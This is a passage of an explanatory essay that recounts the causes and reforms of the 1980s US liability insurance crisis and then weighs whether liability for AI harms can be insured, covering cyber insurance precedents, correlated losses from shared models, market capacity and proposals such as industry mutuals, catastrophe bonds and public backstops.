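A reinsurance shortage could explain why premiums for excess cover rose so much more than premiums for primary cover, if insurers relied more on reinsurance for the largest policies. It could also explain why Canada had a crisis without American tort law, because the same international reinsurers served both countries. It does not explain why general liability premiums nearly tripled while car insurance premiums rose 30 percent. An insurer short of capital would probably give up its least predictable business first, and the law had helped make liability insurance unpredictable.

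### The collusion charge

Consumer groups such as the National Insurance Consumer Organization accused insurers of price gouging. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves most insurance regulation to the states and exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law. The groups argued that the exemption let insurers raise prices together, and noted that earlier price increases had led to years of high profits.

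Abraham thinks a price cartel very unlikely. Insurers had been competing fiercely until about 1983, and the industry had too many firms to police an agreement easily. In Born and Viscusi's 1985 data for general liability, the four largest insurers in a state had on average only 23 percent of the market. Insurers also could not have raised prices to recover past losses, because a new competitor without those losses could have undercut them. Priest objected that a cartel makes money by selling at a high price, so it has no reason to turn away customers willing to pay it.

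Malpractice insurance was more concentrated, and the four largest insurers held 79 percent of the market on average. Abraham concedes that an insurer covering 90 percent of the doctors in a small state might have been able to double some of its rates without conspiring with other insurers and without facing much competition for a while.

The attorneys general of nineteen states, along with many private plaintiffs, made a different charge, mainly about policy terms. They accused four large insurers of conspiring with American and London reinsurers, and with the Insurance Services Office, to change the standard general liability policy. The alleged changes included claims-made cover with a retroactive date, a pollution exclusion and a limit on legal defence costs. The plaintiffs alleged that reinsurers had agreed to withhold reinsurance to force the changes through.

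In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court considered only whether the suits could go ahead. Insurers' antitrust exemption does not cover boycotts, so the Court had to define the term. It held that insurers engage in a boycott when they withhold unrelated business to put pressure on someone, but not when they merely agree to refuse certain policy terms. Some of the allegations met this test. By five votes to four, the Court also held that American antitrust law applied to the London reinsurers, whose alleged conduct was meant to affect the American market and did so. The defendants later settled, so no trial determined whether the conspiracy had existed.

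This version of the charge avoids Priest's objection, because refusing business on the old terms would be a way for insurers to obtain the new ones. But it cannot explain much of the rise in prices, because buyers who still had the older policies paid most of the increase.

### The Working Group and its critics

The US Attorney General's Tort Policy Working Group made eight recommendations in its 1986 report. According to *A Tale of Two Theories* (Kotula, 1987), the group wanted to restore fault as the main basis of liability and have courts insist on credible scientific evidence that the defendant had caused the injury. It also proposed abolishing joint and several liability, limiting the percentage fees that plaintiffs' lawyers charged, and encouraging people to settle disputes outside court.

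Critics attacked its statistics. Kotula notes that its figures on the growth in product liability suits came from federal courts, which handled only 2 percent of civil litigation, and that asbestos cases made up about 31 percent of the federal product suits filed in 1985. State court filings grew by about 9 percent between 1978 and 1984, roughly in line with the population. The average jury award was also misleading, because a few huge awards pulled it up. In Cook County, Illinois, 88 percent of awards in 1983 were below that year's average.

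Kotula also cites an industry study of large product claims from 1985, in which victims who relied mainly on strict liability received $549,000 on average and those who relied mainly on negligence received $560,000. A return to fault-based liability might have reduced the number of successful claims, but nothing in these figures suggests it would have reduced the average payment.

The critics were right that most lawsuits had not changed much, but an insurer's costs depend heavily on the largest awards. Cohen and Whiteman cite research by RAND's Institute for Civil Justice, which found that most jury verdicts had stayed modest and fairly constant while large awards, which accounted for most of the money, were increasing rapidly.

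### What the states changed

Dozens of states passed their first general tort reform laws in response to the crisis, as Abraham reports in *The Causes of the Insurance Crisis*. Between 1985 and 1987, 26 states limited damages in general liability cases and 11 did so specifically for medical malpractice, by Born and Viscusi's count. Some capped non-economic damages, which mainly compensate for pain and suffering. Most caps on compensation ranged from $225,000 in Michigan to $875,000 in New Hampshire. Other states restricted punitive damages, which punish outrageous conduct. Alabama capped them at $100,000, while Idaho made plaintiffs prove that the defendant's conduct was, for example, fraudulent or malicious.

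By June 1987 nearly half the states had abolished or modified joint and several liability. If a city was 10 percent to blame for a $1 million injury and the other defendant was bankrupt, the city could owe the whole $1 million under the old rule. The strictest reforms limited what it owed to $100,000, and the victim went without the rest. Some states kept the old rule for economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages.

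Some reforms changed the collateral source rule, under which courts ignored payments the victim had received from other sources when setting damages. If a victim had $20,000 of medical bills and a health insurer had paid $15,000, the defendant still owed $20,000. Without the rule, the defendant might owe only $5,000. Supporters of the change said it prevented double payment, while opponents said it rewarded the wrongdoer for the victim's prudence in buying insurance.

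In *Taking Advantage of the Torts Crisis*, Sugarman objected that these reforms took money from victims and gave them nothing in return. He wanted to combine limits on lawsuits with up to six months of disability pay, regardless of the cause of the disability, at 85 percent or more of after-tax earnings for most workers.

Congress made it easier for buyers to insure themselves, though it did not rewrite tort law. A 1981 law had allowed manufacturers to form risk retention groups, which are insurers owned by their policyholders, to cover product liability. The Liability Risk Retention Act of 1986 extended this to most commercial liability. Day-care centres or doctors could now set up a group under one state's insurance law and sell cover to members in every state, with little regulation by other states. The Act also let similar businesses buy insurance together from an ordinary insurer. If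 a risk retention group fails, state guaranty funds do not pay its members' claims.

### Did the reforms lower costs?

Born and Viscusi studied the effects of the state reforms using regulators' records of every company that sold general liability or malpractice insurance in each state from 1984 to 1991. The records provided about 67,000 yearly observations for general liability and 8,000 for malpractice. They compared insurers' results with and without limits on damages, controlling for factors such as the insurer's size, the state's income and, in some versions, the previous year's results.

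The loss ratios in the table are insurers' losses per dollar of premium. They are simple averages in which small insurers count as much as large ones, so they are higher than the ratio for the whole industry.

| | General liability | Medical malpractice |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss ratio, 1985 | 1.83 | 1.60 |
| Average loss ratio, 1991 | 1.30 | 1.03 |
| Estimated effect of damage limits on losses | 4–15% lower | 17–25% lower |
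| Estimated effect of damage limits on premiums | 2–8% lower | 4–13% lower |

The premium estimates include only statistically significant results from models that control for the previous year's premiums. Without that control, one general liability model shows far higher premiums in states with damage limits, which Born and Viscusi suggest may reflect the size of the insurers operating there. The finding that losses fell is more reliable, especially for malpractice.

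Because losses fell by more than premiums, insurers kept some of the savings. Limits on damages helped the least profitable insurers most, reducing their general liability loss ratio by 0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.01 for the insurers with the best results. Born and Viscusi point out that the limits may have protected insurers that were bad at choosing their customers.

Dennis Carlton, an economist who commented on the study, found it odd that the benefits to insurers lasted until 1991, because competition should have forced insurers to pass them on to buyers. He also asked whether insurers in the reform states were selling less cover, which would reduce premiums and losses. There was no way to tell from the data, because insurers did not report how much cover they sold. And he was puzzled that the size of a cap made no detectable difference, since a $250,000 cap should affect many more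 awards than an $875,000 one.

### How the crisis ended

The shortage began to ease before most of the reforms could have had much effect. Sugarman reports that the Working Group found in a follow-up that cover was easier to get by the end of 1986, though some sectors still had serious problems. Premiums had also generally risen more slowly in 1986 than in 1985. Yet 16 of the 26 states that limited general liability damages passed such laws in 1987. According to Kotula, legislators in some states that had acted earlier expected lower premiums but received requests for further increases.

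Prices probably also eased in states that had reformed little. Cummins and Danzon found that the industry's markup on general liability returned after 1986 to about its early-1980s level. If damage limits lowered premiums by only 2 to 8 percent, they explain little of the difference between the crisis and the calmer years after it. New capital and the recovery in profits are more likely causes, and both would have helped buyers in every state. The reforms may still have contributed by making insurers less worried about future awards.

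Priest thought that some of the changes in cover might be permanent, but only some of those lasted. Occurrence policies are still the norm in general liability, while claims-made policies are the usual form for company directors and many professionals, whose insurers had less reason to return to open-ended cover. The standard policy still contains the broad pollution exclusion, and businesses that want substantial pollution cover generally buy it separately. Risk retention groups also outlasted the crisis, particularly in health care.

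## Could broad liability for AI harms exceed what insurers can cover?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks advocates of broad AI liability are repeating the mistake behind the 1980s crisis. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025), he says the architects of strict product liability expected manufacturers to make safer products and buy insurance against the remaining claims. Ball writes that their system "almost collapsed parts of the insurance industry" and left cities and day-care centres struggling to get cover. In his view, advocates of AI liability now make the same promise, that AI companies can bear the costs with insurers' help.

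Ball blames the crisis on tort law alone and leaves out the cheap policies of the early 1980s and the shortage of reinsurance. Some of the proposals he worries about are also milder than strict liability. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have made some AI companies liable if they failed to take reasonable care, which Ball acknowledges is a negligence standard. The governor vetoed it and a year later signed SB 53, which relies on reporting instead. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people.

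### Insuring the same injury twice

Many tort scholars still favour strict liability for AI. If nobody can explain how an AI system reached a decision, a victim may be unable to prove that the company was careless or that the product was defective. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) objects that these scholars have overlooked the cost of insurance. His view may carry some weight with judges because he is the reporter for an American Law Institute project on AI liability, and US courts often follow the institute's summaries of the law.

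Suppose a household robot causes an average of $100 of injuries per owner each year, and the owners' health and disability insurance pays for them. Strict liability leads the manufacturer to build a safer robot, which reduces the injuries to $90. But the manufacturer now has to insure against the same injuries, and the cost of lawyers, claims handling and extra damages adds $25 to what each owner pays, which is $15 more than the reduction in injuries is worth.

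This is close to Priest's comparison of first-party and third-party insurance. But Priest thought the extra liability would also make insurance pools collapse, whereas Geistfeld's argument holds even if insurers can supply all the cover AI companies want. He argues that strict liability may be a bad bargain for the people it is meant to protect, though he accepts that it might make AI safer. Whether it is depends on how many injuries strict liability would prevent and how much the second layer of insurance would cost, and there is little evidence on either for AI. The duplication would be smaller where health insurers can reclaim their payments from the victim's award.

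In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Kyle Logue reaches the opposite conclusion about physical injuries. He proposes that manufacturers and businesses using AI should pay for all physical injuries arising from its use, regardless of fault. One of his reasons, which he also gave with Hanson, is that health insurers do not charge people more for using risky products. In the robot example, the higher price might persuade some people not to buy a dangerous robot, a benefit not included in the $10.

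### The record of cyber insurance

Abraham, who blamed unpredictable courts for much of the 1980s crisis, predicts with Sharkey in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that worries about whether AI harms are insurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. One reason is silent coverage, which is cover for a risk that a policy neither names nor excludes. For example, if an AI-controlled warehouse robot injures a visitor, the warehouse's ordinary liability policy may pay even though it does not mention AI.

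Their other reason is that insurers have begun to sell small amounts of affirmative coverage, which expressly covers a named risk. Cyber insurance started this way and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Abraham and Sharkey also want courts to consider each kind of AI harm separately, so that doubts about insuring one kind do not affect liability for another.

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar, are less impressed by cyber insurance. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they explain that the market took off after California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to report breaches of personal data. Customers who learned of breaches sued, and companies wanted insurance to pay for the lawsuits. Officials later hoped that insurers would identify the best security measures and reward companies for using them.

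This mostly did not happen. Companies had no duty to report many other kinds of attack, so insurers lacked data, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers relied on questionnaires, which might record that a company used encryption but not whether the encryption was set up properly. Most insurers based their prices on a company's revenue and industry. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder for insurers, because companies can hide many AI failures and experts disagree about which safeguards work.

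These are mainly reasons to doubt that insurance will make AI safer. An insurer can charge roughly the right total while failing to distinguish safe customers from dangerous ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that cyber insurers have set their total premiums fairly well. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, yet US cyber insurers' losses that year were about 32 cents per dollar of premium. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, so he has an interest in the answer. He blames the pandemic for cyber insurers' later losses, but the ransomware surge that Schwarcz and Wolff describe began before it.

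Cyber insurers also stayed profitable by refusing some of the largest risks. Many exclude attacks by foreign states and attacks on critical infrastructure, and they strictly limit how much cover they sell. The growth of cyber insurance is therefore good evidence that insurers will cover ordinary AI liability, but much weaker evidence that they will cover a catastrophe.

### Losses with a shared cause

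An insurer can cover many expensive accidents if they are unrelated. Suppose it has 10,000 policyholders, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a given year. It expects 100 losses, totaling $100 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about ten losses, so in most years the insurer will pay between $90 million and $110 million.

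Now suppose that all 10,000 firms use the same AI model, and the losses happen only if that model fails. Each firm still has a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million, and the insurer's average yearly cost is still $100 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other year.

The correlation also raises the price. European regulators require insurers to hold enough money to survive 99.5 percent of years. If the losses are independent, the insurer needs about $126 million, of which $26 million is a cushion above the expected cost. If they all depend on one model, it needs the full $10 billion. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for putting their money at risk, the cushion adds about $130 to each firm's premium when losses are independent and $49,500 when they all depend on one model, on top of an expected loss of $10,000.

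Insurers can reduce this problem by spreading their business across customers that use different models. If the 10,000 firms were divided equally among four models that failed independently, the insurer would need $2.5 billion to meet the same standard, because two failures in one year would be very unlikely. In practice, the models might share a weakness, and an insurer may not know which models its customers use, especially if they buy software that relies on another company's model.

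Schwarcz and Wolff think losses of this kind are a real possibility because most businesses rely on foundation models from a small number of companies. These models are large general-purpose AI systems on which others build products. Cyber insurers face a similar problem with Windows and Amazon's cloud services. In the 1980s, by contrast, the shared cause that worried Trebilcock was legal. AI insurers could face both kinds of cause if one model failed in thousands of businesses and a court then adopted a broad rule about who had to pay.

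### How much insurers could pay

The US property and casualty industry, which sells liability insurance, had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023, according to figures Trout takes from state insurance regulators. A loss of $10 billion would be less than 1 percent of that. But the surplus also supports the insurance on homes, cars and businesses across the country. Trout roughly estimates that insurers have promised a total of $30 trillion to $45 trillion in coverage, or about 27 to 41 times their surplus. They can do this only because they do not expect to pay it all at once.

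No single buyer can get cover close to the industry's surplus. Trout finds that the largest policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions of dollars. A few companies combine several policies, but he estimates that no company can buy more than $20 billion of cover. For catastrophic AI harm, the insurers he spoke to might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber policies. Trout expects that if the law required much more than $500 million of cover, insurers would not supply it.

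An AI disaster could cost more than $20 billion. Trout collects estimates for cyber disasters that suggest how much insurance might leave unpaid. One 2023 scenario put the economic damage to the United States at $1.1 trillion over five years. Another estimate from that year put the insured losses from a one-in-250-year cyber disaster at $30 billion. These figures are not directly comparable because they describe different events, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the damage would be uninsured.

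That would not necessarily make liability pointless, because a company also has to pay from its own money. In 2025 Trout thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a sudden $20 billion liability, while many AI start-ups could go bankrupt. His figures for the start-ups are already out of date. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. It had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so victims of a disaster might have to compete with its suppliers for the money.

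### What insurers sell in 2026

Most insurance cover for AI harms is still "silent", meaning that the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes them. Trout reports that in 2025 insurance brokers expected existing policies to pay for most or all of the AI harms seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots. Courts tend to side with the policyholder when a policy is ambiguous. But insurers can change the wording when a policy comes up for renewal, as they did with pollution in 1986. Standard commercial policies typically included terrorism at no extra charge before the attacks of September 11, 2001, but affordable terrorism cover became scarce afterwards.

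Insurers now have standard wording for excluding AI. Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, drafted optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. There seems to be no public count of the policies that contain them. In late 2025, Trout saw insurers writing more AI exclusions but not yet adopting them en masse. The think tank CSIS is more worried. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, it argues that insurance, when it works well, encourages businesses to adopt safeguards, makes those safeguards cheaper and speeds up the spread of new technology.

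Some companies treat the exclusions as a business opportunity. An AIUC employee's reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, published by the Institute for Law & AI, lists AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch among the start-ups that provide dedicated AI cover or help insurers price it. Established insurers sell narrower products, such as the cyber insurer Coalition's cover for deepfake incidents. Abraham and Sharkey describe the market for explicit AI cover as tiny so far.

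Model developers have more trouble getting insured. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025. Another source told the newspaper that the true figure was much lower. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said insurers lacked enough capacity to cover model developers. He added in the original story, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (Criddle and Harris, 2025), that insurers could not afford to pay if one developer's mistake caused losses everywhere at once.

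OpenAI and Anthropic both considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits. OpenAI also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can set money aside and buy reinsurance, but without reinsurance the parent company still bears the whole loss.

More recently, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that its insurance may not be sufficient for the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover one, as reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). Companies have a legal incentive to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is.

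Anthropic also disclosed that its insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that some of its promises to compensate customers have no upper limit, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. These promises, called indemnities, shift to Anthropic risks that its customers might otherwise have insured. If one model fault harmed many customers, they could all bring claims against Anthropic. The copyright settlement is weak evidence about strict liability for injuries, though, because it concerned the use of books, not accidents.

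### Proposals for insuring a catastrophe

Ball would let companies and their customers divide most risks by contract. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he imagines AI systems negotiating these contracts, with an AI company accepting more of the risk when its customer is a florist than when it is a hospital. Companies that took part would be protected from tort claims. But an injured bystander, who had not agreed to any contract, would depend on terms that other people had negotiated. Ball suggests covering catastrophes separately, through collective insurance of the kind used for nuclear power.

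**Industry mutuals.** Trout wants the law to require the leading AI developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. They could not use their own captive insurers, and he hopes they would form a mutual insurer instead. Its members would know the technology better than an outside insurer, and because they would share the losses, each would have a reason to check the others' safety.

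A mutual with very few members cannot spread risk widely. If five developers each paid in $100 million a year, the mutual would need four years without a claim to collect enough for one $2 billion payment. Reinsurers could help, but they would face the same uncertainty as other insurers. If the developers failed to cooperate, Trout proposes that regulators require existing insurers to provide coverage through a joint pool. He expects the pool would charge more than the mutual and do less to prevent losses.

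Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also favours compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a developer's safety. Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence from cyber insurance is a serious objection to both plans, because cyber insurers often had money at stake and still relied on questionnaires. Trout answers that an insurer with a few very large policies has more reason to investigate each customer. He adds that even crude premiums based on a company's size would make developers pay something for deploying risky systems more widely.

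**Catastrophe bonds.** Investors who buy a catastrophe bond receive interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Alphabet has used these bonds for earthquake insurance, and they could bring in money from outside the insurance industry. They would be harder to use for AI because people might argue for years about whether an AI system caused a disaster, whereas an earthquake has a measurable strength and a known date. A three-year bond is also poorly suited to lawsuits that take ten years. Investors like these bonds partly because earthquakes have little to do with the stock market, but an AI disaster could push down technology shares just as bondholders lost money.

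The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear operators to buy insurance and committed the government to cover losses above the insured amount. Insurers formed a joint pool to provide the insurance. Trout favours a similar arrangement, capped strict liability, for a narrow set of AI catastrophes. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault, up to a fixed limit. Insurers would then know the most they could owe, and those covering different defendants would not each have to reserve money for the same accident.

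The nuclear insurers seem to have priced their risk well despite having little accident data. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. The later accident record was closer to the insurers' figure. But their maximum cover has barely grown since 1957 after inflation, and their engineers inspect a limited number of plants whose design changes slowly, whereas AI developers release new models far more often. A cap also leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any losses above it, which would be $80 billion if the limit were $20 billion and the harm came to $100 billion.

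*Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an essay in the magazine Noema, proposes punitive damages for risks too large to insure, since a bankrupt company has no financial reason to care how much more harm it causes. Courts would have to award these damages in smaller cases before any catastrophe, because a company bankrupted by a catastrophe could not pay them. This might make developers more careful, but it would not compensate the catastrophe's victims.

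**Public backstops.** The government could instead pay losses above a certain amount, as it agreed to do for terrorism after 2001. It can borrow far more than any insurer and does not have to hold the money in advance. If it provides this protection for free, though, AI companies and their insurers have less reason to prevent the worst accidents. Trout suggests charging each developer according to its risk, but officials would then have to estimate the same probabilities that insurers find hard to estimate. Cyber insurers have at times asked for a federal backstop, but Schwarcz and Wolff report that it remains unclear which attacks the government would count as catastrophic and what it would demand from insurers in return.
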